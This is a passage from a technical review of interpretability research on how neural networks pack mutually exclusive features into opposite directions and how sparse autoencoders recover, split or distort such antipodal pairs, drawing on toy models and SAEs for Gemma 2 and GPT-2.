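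Above 6 dimensions, the network needs fewer antipodal pairs. To store 12 features in 10 dimensions, it needs only two pairs, since the other eight features can each have their own dimension. This fits the prediction that exclusive features share a dimension only if the network can use the space that sharing frees.

Prieto and colleagues found the same change when they repeated the experiment with features whose correlations follow a figure of eight or the surface of a sphere instead of a circle. In both cases, features overlapped similarly in the linear and ReLU autoencoders when there were two or three dimensions. With more dimensions, the overlaps diverged, and each feature in the ReLU autoencoder overlapped with only a few others.

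### When overlap helps

The circle is useful below 6 dimensions because neighbouring features help to reconstruct each other. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. In a linear autoencoder, if the data vary in no more directions than the hidden layer has dimensions, the interference on feature i is exactly

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ

where xᵢ is the feature's value, measured from its average. The feature's own signal contributes ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ, and the other active features supply the rest. The error is zero even though each direction is much shorter than 1.

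For example, the twelve months can be represented as directions equally spaced around a circle in two dimensions. The linear solution gives each direction a squared length of 1/6. If January and the two months on each side of it are active, and there is no bias, the readout for January is 0.62. January's own signal supplies 0.17 of this, and the other four active months supply the rest. The readouts are 0.54 for December and February, 0.31 for November and March, and exactly 0 for April and October. The remaining months have negative readouts, which a ReLU sets to zero. The reconstruction is rough, but it separates the active months from the inactive ones using only two dimensions.

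The same weights would be almost useless for exclusive months. If only January were active, its readout would be 0.17, and the readouts for December and February would each be 0.14, even though both are absent.

Weight decay favours constructive interference because it penalises long directions. If a network relies on the ReLU to remove interference, each stored feature needs a direction of length near 1, so the squared lengths add up to about the number of features. In the linear solution, they add up to the number of dimensions. For the 12 months, the total is 12 for six antipodal pairs and 2 for the circle. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, it is about 10,000 with the ReLU and 1,000 in the linear solution.

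Two kinds of circle that would look alike in a plot also differ in the length of their feature directions. The earlier construction for twelve exclusive on/off features needs a squared length of 7.46 per feature and a large negative bias, compared with 1/6 per feature here. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes the circle for exclusive features with n-grams (short sequences of tokens) in mind, and treats large weights and negative biases as suggestive evidence of superposition. A circle of short directions suggests features that occur together, while a circle of long directions with strongly negative biases could represent exclusive features.

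The loss function also affects how closely exclusive features can pack together. In *Alternative models of superposition*, Roe and Goldstein trained a linear model with a loss that counts only the error on one target feature and ignores false readouts of all others. With one feature active at a time, the model fitted more than 50 features into two dimensions, meaning that the active feature had the highest output. The result shows that the penalty on false readouts keeps exclusive features apart in the standard toy model. A commenter on the post objected that ignoring false readouts makes the task unrealistically easy.

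### Words in passages of Wikipedia

Prieto and colleagues trained the same ReLU autoencoder on word occurrences in about 1.6 million blocks of Wikipedia text. Its features are the 10,000 most frequent words in the WikiText-103 collection, excluding common words such as prepositions. The researchers call this setting Bag-of-Words Superposition because it ignores word order.

In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the directions of the 12 months form a circle in calendar order. Prieto and colleagues found this circle with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The same analysis of the raw month data also gives a circle, so the network has preserved a pattern in the text. A linear decoder recovers 98% of the variance of the months from the hidden layer, although no month's direction is perpendicular to all the others, so reading the pattern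 does not require a ReLU.

This circle alone doesn't show that January and July have opposite directions. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average of the vectors first, so the two months can appear on opposite sides of the circle even if all twelve directions have positive cosines with each other.

Seasonal words lie near the months they occur with. "Christmas" reaches a readout of only 0.2 when it appears alone, but other words, such as "December", improve its reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contain it. If a block mentions every month, the months' contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel, which prevents a false readout. When related words appear without "Christmas", the same network's negative bias and ReLU remove much of the remaining interference.

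Related words also form clusters, for example of sports, names or verbs. The clusters are distinct in a model with 200 dimensions and weaker in one with 800, but adding weight decay restores them. Both effects agree with the argument about lengths. Clusters appear even among words that the network reconstructs badly, so a word's meaningful position does not show that the network represents it accurately.

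A single network can use different arrangements for different words. In a model with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues checked which words a linear decoder could recover, using a threshold of 0.5 on the reconstruction score. It recovered the 522 most frequent words, and only the nonlinear decoder recovered another 4,073. More than half of the vocabulary falls into neither group. Frequency also affects how soon the geometry changes. As the number of dimensions grows, the months become almost perpendicular while the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, stay in an ordered arrangement.

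The main patterns recur in other settings. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the days of the week form a circle. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, was trained to predict, at each position, which words had already appeared in the text. It also developed clusters and a circle of months.

None of these experiments tests the case where only one month can be active on each token, because the transformer's target also covers the whole passage so far. Constructive interference is more effective with larger windows. When Prieto and colleagues included more text in each input, a linear decoder could reproduce more of the autoencoder's output. With one word per input, no two features would be active together, so there would be no constructive interference.

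The fact that no two months are active on the same token could not produce the calendar order either, because it gives every pair of months the same co-activation rate, zero. If a language model arranges months in order, the order must come from how often months occur together across longer stretches of text, from similarities between the contexts they appear in, or from a task that uses the order.

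*SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the superposition hypothesis does not explain the ordered circles of days and months. The bag-of-words results weaken that argument, because Prieto and colleagues obtained an ordered circle just by compressing features that each had a single direction. But this explanation depends on co-occurrence, so it applies only to the extent that the network has to represent several of the words at once.

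### Circles without correlated inputs

Networks can also form circles when the inputs have no correlations. Prieto and colleagues showed this with a network trained on modular addition. The network takes a pair of integers from 0 to 112 and has to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. Each pair appears only once in the training and validation data combined, so no integer occurs more often with one partner than with another.

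The learned vectors for the integers nevertheless contain circles. Their coordinates are the sines and cosines of angles proportional to the integer, and the network uses them to do the addition. In the paper's terms, these coordinates are value-coding features. A presence-coding feature instead records whether a property is present, such as whether the token is the word "cat".

In a second experiment, the network was trained to predict which of eight compass directions leads from one city to another, using the 1,000 largest US cities. A linear probe trained on the vectors of some cities then predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98, so the vectors encode the cities' locations.

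To check that the networks use these values, Prieto and colleagues removed parts of the vectors:

| | Accuracy on city directions | Accuracy on modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Full vectors | 97.9% | 100% |
| Value-coding part only | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Value-coding part removed | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The value-coding part takes up less than 10% of the dimensions but accounts for most of the accuracy. These circles and maps therefore have a function in the computation and are not just a result of compression.

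In these tasks, the network keeps the vectors of the two integers in separate positions. Each position holds exactly one of 113 integers, so the integers within a position are mutually exclusive on/off features, and the network has only 100 dimensions for them. Many arrangements, including antipodal pairs, would cause little interference, but the network learned circles that make the addition possible. Exclusive features can be arranged in many ways with little interference, so the task can determine their positions.

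Prieto and colleagues propose telling the two kinds of structure apart by comparing the arrangement of features with their co-activation rates. If features that occur together lie close to each other, superposition of correlated features is a plausible cause. If the structure appears without such correlations, value coding is more likely. The test works well when the experimenter controls the data. It is less decisive for months in ordinary text, which occur together in calendar order and also have numerical positions that a model can use. Prieto and colleagues leave separating these causes in real models to future research.

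### Whether the arrangement repeats

If co-activation determines the geometry, networks trained from different random starting points should arrive at similar arrangements. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) measures this in small classifiers. The input contains evidence for k classes. One linear layer compresses the input into m dimensions, and a second produces a score for each class. The correct answer is the class with the most total evidence.

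They compared three kinds of data. In the uncorrelated condition, all inputs are independent. In the paired condition, an input for one class is active whenever its partner in another class is, so the correlation is positive. In the global condition, each sample has a random phase φ, and the inputs for class c are active with probability

p_base + A cos(φ + 2πc/k)

The covariance between two classes that are d steps apart is then (A²/2)cos(2πd/k). With six classes, it is positive for neighbours and negative for classes two or three steps apart. But classes in the global condition are far from mutually exclusive. A cannot exceed p_base, because some probabilities would then be negative, so even classes on opposite sides of the cycle are active together at least half as often as they would be if they were independent.

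For each condition, Stevinson and colleagues trained ten models and computed the cosine between every pair of class directions in each model. They measured the similarity of two models as the correlation between their sets of cosines, which does not change if one model's space is rotated. The table gives the average similarity over the 45 pairs of models in each condition.

| Classes and dimensions | Uncorrelated | Paired | Global |
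|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in 2 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 in 10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 in 30 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

With global correlations, the models arrive at nearly the same geometry, and this largely holds in bigger models. The directions depend mostly on the random starting point when the data is uncorrelated. The differences are statistically significant in the paper's tests. The 45 comparisons are not independent, because they come from only ten models, but the gap between 0.18 and 0.92 is too large to depend on the exact test.

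Paired features took perpendicular directions, as in the experiments with correlated sets, and the rest of the arrangement varied. This explains why the similarity between networks falls in larger models. Three of the 15 cosines are between paired features when there are six classes, but only 45 of 4,005 are when there are 90. Two networks could likewise put every pair of exclusive features in opposite directions and still have a low overall similarity, so a test for exclusion has to measure the cosines within those pairs.

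The image classifiers in the same study come closer to mutual exclusion, because each picture has exactly one correct label. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and compressed the representation to a few dimensions just before the output. With two dimensions, the cosines between class directions had a correlation of 0.99 across training runs. Classes that look alike, such as "cat" and "dog", had directions closer together.

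The agreement disappeared when training started from a network that had already learned from millions of other images. This network classified almost every picture correctly, and its class directions were about equally spaced, in an order that varied from run to run. The labels were just as exclusive as before, so exclusion alone had not produced the repeated order. The paper attributes that order to classes that the weaker networks had difficulty distinguishing. These directions are for reading out classes, not storing input features, but the result agrees with the earlier calculation, which did not determine the order within a large exclusive set.

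### Which predictions held

The experiments support the cost argument under specific conditions, and the number of features per dimension matters most:

| Prediction | Where it held |
|---|---|
| Exclusive features take opposite directions | Two sets of two in two dimensions (Elhage and colleagues); anti-correlated features among 12, in 6 to 10 dimensions (Prieto and colleagues) |
| Rare independent features also form antipodal pairs | 400 features in 30 dimensions, over a wide range of sparsity (Elhage and colleagues) |
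| Overlap disappears when there is enough room | 12 features in about 12 dimensions (Prieto and colleagues) |
| Positive overlap helps only features that occur together | 12 features in fewer than 6 dimensions, and words in passages (Prieto and colleagues) |
| Exclusion leaves the order within a large set open | Image classes in a pretrained network (Stevinson and colleagues) |

None of these experiments covers the case closest to a language model, which is a layer with hundreds or thousands of dimensions and many large sets of rare, exclusive features with graded values. The clearest test of exclusion used only four features. The experiment with 10,000 words was realistic in scale but measured co-occurrence in passages. Shi and colleagues also stress that the geometry depends on the training objective as well as on the features. They cite a toy model with a quadratic objective that favours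 one large block of overlapping features in cases where the ReLU model forms small separate shapes. A language model is trained to predict text, with no direct penalty for misreading a feature, so its geometry could differ from that of either toy model.

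## What a sparse autoencoder does to exclusive features whose directions are known

If a language model stores exclusive features in opposite directions, an SAE trained on its activations should contain opposite decoder directions. The true directions in a language model are unknown, so researchers have tested SAEs on small models and synthetic data. In these experiments, SAEs sometimes appear to miss one of two features stored in opposite directions. They also sometimes learn decoder directions with negative cosines for features that are perpendicular in the data.

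### Two exclusive pairs and a choice of axes

The simplest test trains SAEs on the hidden activations of the two-dimensional toy model with frequent exclusive features. Every input contains either feature x₁ or x₂, and either y₁ or y₂. The model stores the two features of each pair in opposite directions along one axis, and the two pairs' axes are perpendicular. Training uses an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the entries in the SAE's code.

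Most of these SAEs learned directions halfway between the axes, such as one for "x₁ together with y₁". When the two active features always had the same value, only one of five SAEs learned any of the true features. When the values were independent, the SAEs learned the combinations more cleanly.

A commenter on the experiment objected that this is not a failure, because the hidden activations contain no record of the axes the experimenters had in mind. Four latents, in two opposite pairs along any two perpendicular axes, can reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, so only the L1 penalty favours one choice of axes over another. A second commenter calculated the penalty's effect when two features have the same value A. The code entries add up to 2A if the latents lie along the true axes, but only √2·A if they lie along the diagonals, because a single latent can then reconstruct the point.

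The same calculation works for the other datasets. The table assumes feature directions of length 1 and values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Data | Average sum of code entries, true axes | Average sum, diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Two active features with equal values | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Two active features with independent values | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Only one active feature on 75% of inputs, otherwise two with independent values | 0.63 | 0.77 |

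The true axes give a lower loss once more than about 22% of inputs contain a single feature. When 75% of inputs in the experiment had a single feature, more SAEs found the true features, but some still learned combinations, so training does not always reach the lowest-loss solution. The last row is the most relevant to language models, whose features are inactive on most inputs.

Both choices of axes give two antipodal pairs of latents. On the diagonals, the latent for "x₁ with y₁" lies opposite the one for "x₂ with y₂", and these two combinations also never occur together. Counting antipodal latents would correctly show that features share dimensions, but reading the features off the diagonal latents would give the wrong ones.

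### One latent for two opposite features

A larger experiment in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* suggests that packing can also leave no antipodal latents. The toy model has 32 features and 8 dimensions. Each feature is inactive on 95% of inputs and is 10% less important than the one before. The trained network represents the 22 most important features and drops the rest. The SAE has 128 latents and a TopK encoder (k = 4), which keeps only the four largest entries of the code.

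Each of the 22 features was matched to the SAE latent whose decoder direction had the largest absolute cosine with the feature's direction. By this measure the SAE recovered all 22, with absolute cosines above 0.90. But when each feature was presented alone in 500 inputs, the matched latent never fired for two of the 22.

Feature 8 forms an antipodal pair with feature 1, and feature 5 forms one with feature 0. The latent matched to feature 8 has a cosine of −0.9997 with it and fires for feature 1 instead. Likewise, the latent matched to feature 5 has a cosine of −0.9998 with it and fires for feature 0. Each latent responds to only one end of its axis because the encoder passes only positive values.

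The decoder direction still works for steering. Setting the first latent to a negative value, which its encoder never produces, raised the readout of feature 8 by 310 times the average change in the other readouts. For feature 5, the ratio was 203. Setting the latents to zero had no effect on either feature because both latents were already zero.

If no other latent covers the silent side, a search for antipodal latents will miss an axis that the network uses for two features. The experiment does not rule out another latent, because the matching ignored the sign of the cosine and kept only the best latent. A slightly less precise latent could still fire for feature 8, and the reconstruction error suggests that some latent does. By the earlier loss calculation, never reconstructing two features this frequent would add 0.033 to the squared error, but the average error was only 0.011 in an earlier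 set of three runs with the same settings.

The paper argues that silent matches follow from the antipodal geometry and that no improvement in the SAE can remove them. Theory points the other way. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, studied the best possible dictionary for a loss of this form:

squared reconstruction error + 2λ × (sum of the code entries)

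Adding a latent lowers this loss whenever the reconstruction error on some input is longer than λ. If the SAE has no latent for one side of an axis, the error on that side is as long as the feature's value, which can be up to 1. So with spare latents and a modest penalty, the best dictionary has a latent for each side. A TopK encoder has no such penalty, and its limit of k = 4 active latents is well above the average number of represented features in an input, which is 22 × 0.05 = 1.1.

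An SAE should recover antipodal pairs easily. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) analyses independent features and, in Dorrell's summary, finds that an SAE recovers them if they are extremely sparse and no two overlap positively. Features in antipodal pairs meet the overlap condition when the pairs are perpendicular to each other. A synthetic test in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this. An SAE whose codes could be negative matched a non-negative SAE with twice as many latents, as expected if the non-negative SAE uses a separate latent for each side of an axis.

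Silent matches are therefore more likely a training failure than a necessity, but such failures could be common. The toy model has at least three antipodal pairs. In the better SAE, two pairs had a silent match, while both features of the third pair triggered their latents. In a second SAE with k = 13, which recovered features less well in general, each of the three pairs shared a latent. In the earlier runs, the share of features with an absolute cosine above 0.90 fell from 100% at k = 4 to 53% at k = 6 and 11% at k = 13.

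The evidence comes from a single author and one training run per SAE. The same test on an SAE for the language model GPT-2 small used concept directions estimated from example prompts. Only 7 of 83 concepts had a latent that matched well enough, and one of those seven latents never fired.

### Negative cosines that the SAE creates

The opposite error is also possible. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs on perpendicular features in *Sparse but Wrong*, so any overlap between decoder directions had to come from the SAE. Their smaller experiment has five features in 20 dimensions. Each is active on 40% of inputs, so an average of two are active at once (a true L0 of 2). One feature, f₀, has a correlation of −0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another.

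The experiment used BatchTopK encoders, which keep the largest entries across a whole batch of inputs, so the average L0 can be a fraction. With an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five features correctly. An SAE that started from the correct solution and was trained with an L0 of 1.8 drifted away from it. The latents for f₁ to f₄ each gained a negative component of f₀ but no component of one another.

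The added component was positive when the correlation was positive and absent when there was no correlation. The mixing grew as the correlation became stronger and as L0 fell from 2 to 1.7. At L0 values below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the true features. The same pattern appeared when the true features themselves overlapped slightly.

These features are anti-correlated but not exclusive. If the correlation between their on/off variables is −0.4, f₀ and f₁ are active together on 6.4% of inputs, compared with 16% for independent features. Strictly exclusive features at this frequency would have a correlation of −0.67, which the experiments did not reach.

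The larger design has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. The most frequent feature is active on 34.5% of inputs and the rarest on 5%. The table shows the results at three settings.

| L0 of the SAE | What it learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes several features, and those for frequent features suffer most |
| 11 | All features correctly |
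| 18 | Many correct latents, and others that mix features |

At an L0 of 5, an SAE with the wrong dictionary reconstructs the data better than one built from the true features and limited to the same L0, with a mean squared error of 2.73 compared with 4.88. Low reconstruction error is therefore no evidence that the decoder directions are correct. The wrong directions also tend to persist when L0 is raised later. SAEs that started with an L0 of 2 and moved up to 11 during training still had many wrong latents at the end, while those that came down from 20 recovered.

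### Where the minus sign comes from

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the correct dictionary is unstable when L0 is too low. The proof covers SAEs without biases whose encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. Suppose features i and j are sometimes both active while only the latent for i gets a place in the code. Then adding a little of j's direction to that latent changes the expected error at the rate

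−2 P(A) E[mᵢmⱼ | A]

Here A is the event just described, and mᵢ and mⱼ are the values of the two features. In one of the paper's examples, two features occur together on 40% of inputs, the first occurs alone on another 40%, and only one latent may fire. The correct dictionary has an expected error of 0.4. Replacing the first latent with a mixture of about 60% of one feature and 40% of the other lowers the error to 0.154.

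For strictly exclusive features, event A never happens, so the theorem gives no reason to mix them. It doesn't explain negative mixing either, because both values are positive and the formula always favours adding a positive amount of j. The paper says the direction reverses for anti-correlated features, but this doesn't follow from the formula, and the evidence for the minus sign is experimental.

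A likely explanation is the decoder bias, which the proof leaves out. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed its role in an earlier experiment, in *Feature Hedging*, by training an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular features, each with the value 1 when active. The latent tracked f₁, which was active on 25% of inputs. When f₂ was active on 20% of inputs, independently of f₁, the latent learned f₁ correctly, and the bias took on the average of f₂, which is 0.2 times its direction.

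They then made f₂ active on 10% of the inputs that contain f₁ and on 20% of the others. The latent gained a negative component of f₂. If it fires exactly when f₁ is active, the best constant guess for f₂ is 0.1 when it fires and 0.2 when it doesn't. The bias supplies 0.2 everywhere, so the latent has to subtract 0.1. In general, the amount of f₂ in the latent is

P(f₂ | f₁) − P(f₂ | not f₁)

The formula is only approximate, because the encoder also changes. When f₂ could occur only with f₁, on 20% of the inputs containing f₁, the formula gives 0.2 for the ratio of f₂ to f₁ in the latent, but the ratio after training was about 0.25.

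For two equally frequent exclusive features, the formula gives their correlation, which is about −0.01 if each is active on 1% of inputs. Exclusion between rare features therefore causes very little mixing in this way, far too little to produce an antipodal pair. Frequent features are more prone to this mixing, but the cost argument also predicts the clearest packing for them.

In the single-latent experiment, giving the SAE a second latent removed the negative component. A larger L1 penalty did not, because subtracting f₂ does not make the latent fire more often. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that width and L0 both affect how much an SAE mixes features. An SAE with 25 latents for their 50 features still mixed them at its best L0, though less than at other L0 values.

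### Average cosine as a warning sign

To detect such mixing without knowing the true features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average the absolute cosine between every pair of decoder directions. In the design with 50 features, this average is lowest at the true L0. That remains roughly true when the features share only 40 dimensions and so must overlap.

A simple case shows how mixing raises the average cosine. If two latents contain the amounts γ₁ and γ₂ of the same third feature and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine is γ₁γ₂. If both amounts are −0.3, each latent has a cosine of −0.3 with the third feature's own latent, but the two have a cosine of +0.09 with each other. Negative mixing produces positive cosines as well as negative ones. If the SAE has no latent for the third feature, only the positive cosine can be observed.

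The average absolute cosine discards these signs, and it doesn't distinguish mixing from overlap in the network itself. It is more useful for comparing SAEs trained on the same activations. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, two small language models, the average rises sharply when L0 is low. The SAEs detect labelled concepts best at an L0 of about 200, just above that range. Some of the curves of the average against L0 have a broad minimum, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure for ruling out bad settings rather than finding an exact optimum.

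Most of the public SAEs surveyed have an L0 below 100, so modest negative cosines in their dictionaries may come from the SAE. A simple check is to train SAEs with several L0 values on the same activations and see whether the cosines shrink.

### Which angles the training objective allows

An SAE could also distort exclusive features if its objective favoured particular angles between latents. Dorrell derived conditions that any optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty must satisfy. For two latents that are sometimes both off, the condition on their cosine c is

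1 − c ≤ (largest value of latent 2 while latent 1 is off) / (average value of latent 2)

The inequality must also hold with the two latents swapped. If two exclusive latents are each either off or at a fixed value, and each fires with probability q, the right side is 1/q. The left side is at most 2, so every angle is allowed if q is at most 1/2. For a larger exclusive set, the sum of qⱼ(1 − cₖⱼ) over the other latents j must be at most 1 for each latent k. If the twelve months together appear on 1% of tokens, this sum is at most 0.02.

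For rare exclusive features, the objective therefore allows the decoder directions to have the same angles between them as in the network. Because exclusive features have a negative covariance, the penalty pushes features that are perpendicular in the network to slightly more than 90 degrees apart in the decoder. This distortion disappears as the penalty approaches zero.

The condition has a much stronger effect on a feature that occurs only alongside another. A "labrador" feature is never active while "dog" is off, so the right side is 0 and the cosine would have to be 1. The two therefore can't remain separate latents that each fire whenever their feature is present. The SAE can solve this by turning off the "dog" latent whenever the "labrador" latent fires, which researchers call feature absorption.

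Absorption makes latents exclusive even though their features are not. According to Chanin and colleagues, the specific latent's decoder direction then includes the broad feature, because the broad latent no longer supplies it. If the two features are perpendicular and equally strong, the cosine between the latents' decoder directions is 0.71. A pair of latents that never fire together and overlap positively may therefore result from absorption, which matters for any test that uses latents to measure exclusion.

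Dorrell checked the pairwise condition in an SAE for GPT-2 small. Among 14 million ordered pairs of fairly active latents, none violated it on the kind of text used for training. Meeting the conditions doesn't rule out the training failures and low-L0 mixing seen in practice, because the conditions are necessary but not sufficient and apply to an ideal dictionary.

### One signed quantity, two latents

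The remaining cause of antipodal latents is that code entries can't be negative. Dorrell found the exact solution when each data point is a single number. With a small penalty, the best bias is the median of the data, and the SAE needs one latent for each side of the median that has data. A quantity with values on both sides of its median therefore gets two latents with opposite decoder directions. If the quantity is at its lowest value on more than half of all inputs, that value is the median and one latent is enough.

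Neither latent in such a pair fires on more than half of the inputs. This fits the dense antipodal latents that researchers found in Gemma 2. A signed quantity can also be sparse. Suppose one is 0 on 90% of tokens, positive on 5% and negative on 5%. Its median is 0, so the SAE still needs two latents, and each fires on only 5% of tokens.

Two exclusive features packed in opposite directions, each active on 5% of tokens, can give exactly the same activations as one signed quantity, so no SAE can distinguish the two cases. Firing rates help only a little. If a pair of latents together fires on most tokens, it probably represents a signed quantity, since most features are rare, but a pair that rarely fires could be either.

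Several recent SAEs allow negative codes, so one latent can cover both ends of an axis. *AbsTopK* (2025) keeps the entries with the largest absolute values. The paper reports better results on four language models than TopK and JumpReLU, two common non-negative encoders. It also describes a latent that captures contrasting concepts at its two ends. But *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that AbsTopK reconstructs the activations of Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2 less accurately than TopK does, and suggests that differences in training may explain the disagreement.

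Wieciech and colleagues looked at how often signed latents use both ends. They trained SAEs on three kinds of activations in each of two language models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. At an L0 of 64, between 4% and 77% of latents fired often enough with each sign for the researchers to calibrate both ends. But in a blinded review, the two ends rarely had meanings that a person could name as opposites.

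This fits packing of unrelated features, but it doesn't prove that the language model packed them, because a signed SAE can itself put two unrelated features on one axis to save latents. Wieciech and colleagues warn that such cases inflate their count. They also found that a single signed latent could steer the model in both directions, while a pair of "opposite" non-negative latents could not, so even latents that look opposite may not be two halves of one quantity.

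The signed SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as non-negative ones with twice as many latents. This could be because the larger dictionaries contained many antipodal pairs, or because many of their latents were dead, meaning they never fired. In the most extreme comparison, 83.5% of the non-negative SAE's 32,768 latents were dead, which left about 5,400 in use. Almost all of the signed SAE's 16,384 latents were in use, so it had about three times as many working latents despite its smaller dictionary.

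Negative codes can still help identify distortion. If an antipodal pair of latents becomes one latent in a signed SAE, the two probably shared an axis in the activations, either because the model packed two features onto it or because it represents a signed quantity. Latents that result from partial negative mixing should not merge.

The table shows what to expect from a pair of latents under each cause. The entries for packing and signed quantities at different values of L0 come from theory, because no experiment has varied L0 while tracking known pairs of both kinds.

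| Cause | Cosine between decoder directions | Firing rates | Dependence on L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network packs two exclusive features into one dimension | Near −1, or no visible pair if one latent is missing | Each latent fires as often as its feature, usually rarely, and never with the other | The angle should stay the same near the correct L0 |
| The SAE splits one signed quantity | Near −1 | At most half of inputs each, possibly far fewer, and never together | The angle should stay the same near the correct L0 |
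| The SAE mixes in a negative component of an anti-correlated feature | Below 0, and close to 0 if the features are rare | Strongest for frequent features, which may still fire together | Grows as L0 falls below the true value, and disappears at the true value if the SAE has enough latents |
| The L1 penalty tilts exclusive features | Slightly below 0 | Never together | Disappears as the penalty weakens and L0 rises |
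| The SAE absorbs a broad feature into a specific latent | Above 0 | Never together, although the features are | Comes from the pressure for sparsity, and changing L0 does not remove it |

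## Opposite pairs of latents in language-model autoencoders

The clearest antipodal pairs in SAEs for language models occur among dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. Most of these pairs probably represent a single quantity that the SAE has split in two. Some latents with almost exactly opposite directions have labels that appear unrelated. Packing unrelated features into opposite directions would produce such pairs, but these latents could also be dense. There is much less evidence about pairs of sparse latents.

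### Dense latents and the antipodality score

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, examined SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection, with about 16,000 latents each. These SAEs reconstruct the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, which is the activation vector that each layer reads and adds its output to. For every latent i, they computed an antipodality score:

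sᵢ = maxⱼ≠ᵢ [cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)]

Here eᵢ is the latent's encoder direction and dᵢ its decoder direction. The score is close to 1 if some other latent has nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues checked the cosines and found that the highest scores come only from opposite pairs.

A score above 0.9 requires both cosines to be below −0.9, and if they are equal, each must be below about −0.95. For random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional residual stream, even the highest score in the dictionary would be below 0.01.

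The score rises strongly with firing rate. Most dense latents score above 0.9, especially those that fire on more than 30% of tokens. Sun and colleagues found the same trend in TopK SAEs they trained on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, so the trend doesn't depend on one SAE design or language model.

Dense latents make up about 0.6% of the dictionary in the SAE at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. In that SAE, 21 dense latents promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter. These are 20% of all its dense latents, so the total is about 105. Since each fires on more than one token in ten, an average of at least ten are active per token.

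The two latents in a pair also exclude each other. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports that most latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens have an opposite partner that never fires with them. This is unlikely to be chance, because two independent latents that each fire on 30% of tokens would fire together on 9% of them, or 90,000 in a million.

But the encoder directions alone may explain this exclusion. Suppose they are u and −u. The first latent fires when u·a is above some threshold t₁, and the second fires when −u·a is above t₂. Both can fire only if u·a lies between t₁ and −t₂, which is impossible when t₁ + t₂ is zero or more, whatever the text contains. In that case, their exclusion is not independent evidence that the language model placed two mutually exclusive features in opposite directions.

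### Retraining without the dense directions

To test whether dense latents are a side effect of SAE training, Sun and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They then removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. For comparison, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

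The SAE without the dense subspace learned almost no dense latents, while the comparison SAE learned many. If training produced dense latents from any kind of activations, they should have reappeared in the SAE without the subspace. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not remove dense latents, and their number settled within about 100,000 steps.

The comparison is fairly strong. If most dense latents belong to opposite pairs, they span only about half as many dimensions as there are latents, so the comparison SAE probably lost more dimensions than the SAE without the dense subspace. It still kept its dense latents. However, Sun and colleagues matched the two subspaces by number of latents, so the subspaces may have differed in how much of the activations' variance they carried.

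The test shows that the dense latents depend on particular directions in the model's activations, but not what the model stores there. Removing the subspace would eliminate the pairs whether each axis held one signed quantity or two features pointing in opposite directions.

It also doesn't show that each pair matches one of the model's own axes. According to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, SAEs with different random starting points find the same dense subspace but different latents within it. The toy model with two exclusive pairs had the same ambiguity between the true axes and the diagonals. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that dense latents may span the right subspace without aligning with the model's own dense features.

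### A pair that follows the topic

Latents 7541 and 2009 at layer 12 form an antipodal pair whose meaning changes with the text. Each fires on long runs of tokens, and the active latent often switches when the topic does. In one document, they separate facts about a casino from a search for a buyer. In another, they separate healthcare from a press conference.

Sun and colleagues call these context-binding latents. Their hypothesis is that the shared direction works like a register, a place where the model keeps track of which of the current text's topics is active. They tested whether it affects what the model writes:

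1. They gave Gemma 2 2B a passage of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each latent of the pair fired.
2. The model continued the passage without any intervention.
3. It then continued the passage again under steering towards each latent. For this, they removed the pair's subspace from the activation and added one latent's direction at twice the strength it had earlier in the passage.
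4. Another language model judged whether each continuation was closer to the first latent's phrases, closer to the second's, or unclear.

The measure of success is the share of changed judgements that moved in the intended direction. If steering only caused random changes, about half would move that way. The share was 76.5% for another pair at layer 12 and 81.5% for one at layer 13. Sun and colleagues plotted only pairs with at least 40 changed judgements. With 40 independent changes, a pair with no real effect would reach 75% about once in a thousand times. Some pairs therefore affect the topic, even after allowing for these being among the best of those tested.

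Each latent's meaning seems to be specific to the passage. When the judge compared the same kind of continuations with phrases from other passages, it usually could not match them to either latent. For latents 7541 and 2009, the share of unclear judgements rose from 4% to 71%. Across the 11 best-scoring pairs, the share was at most 5% with phrases from the same passage and at least 53% with phrases from other passages.

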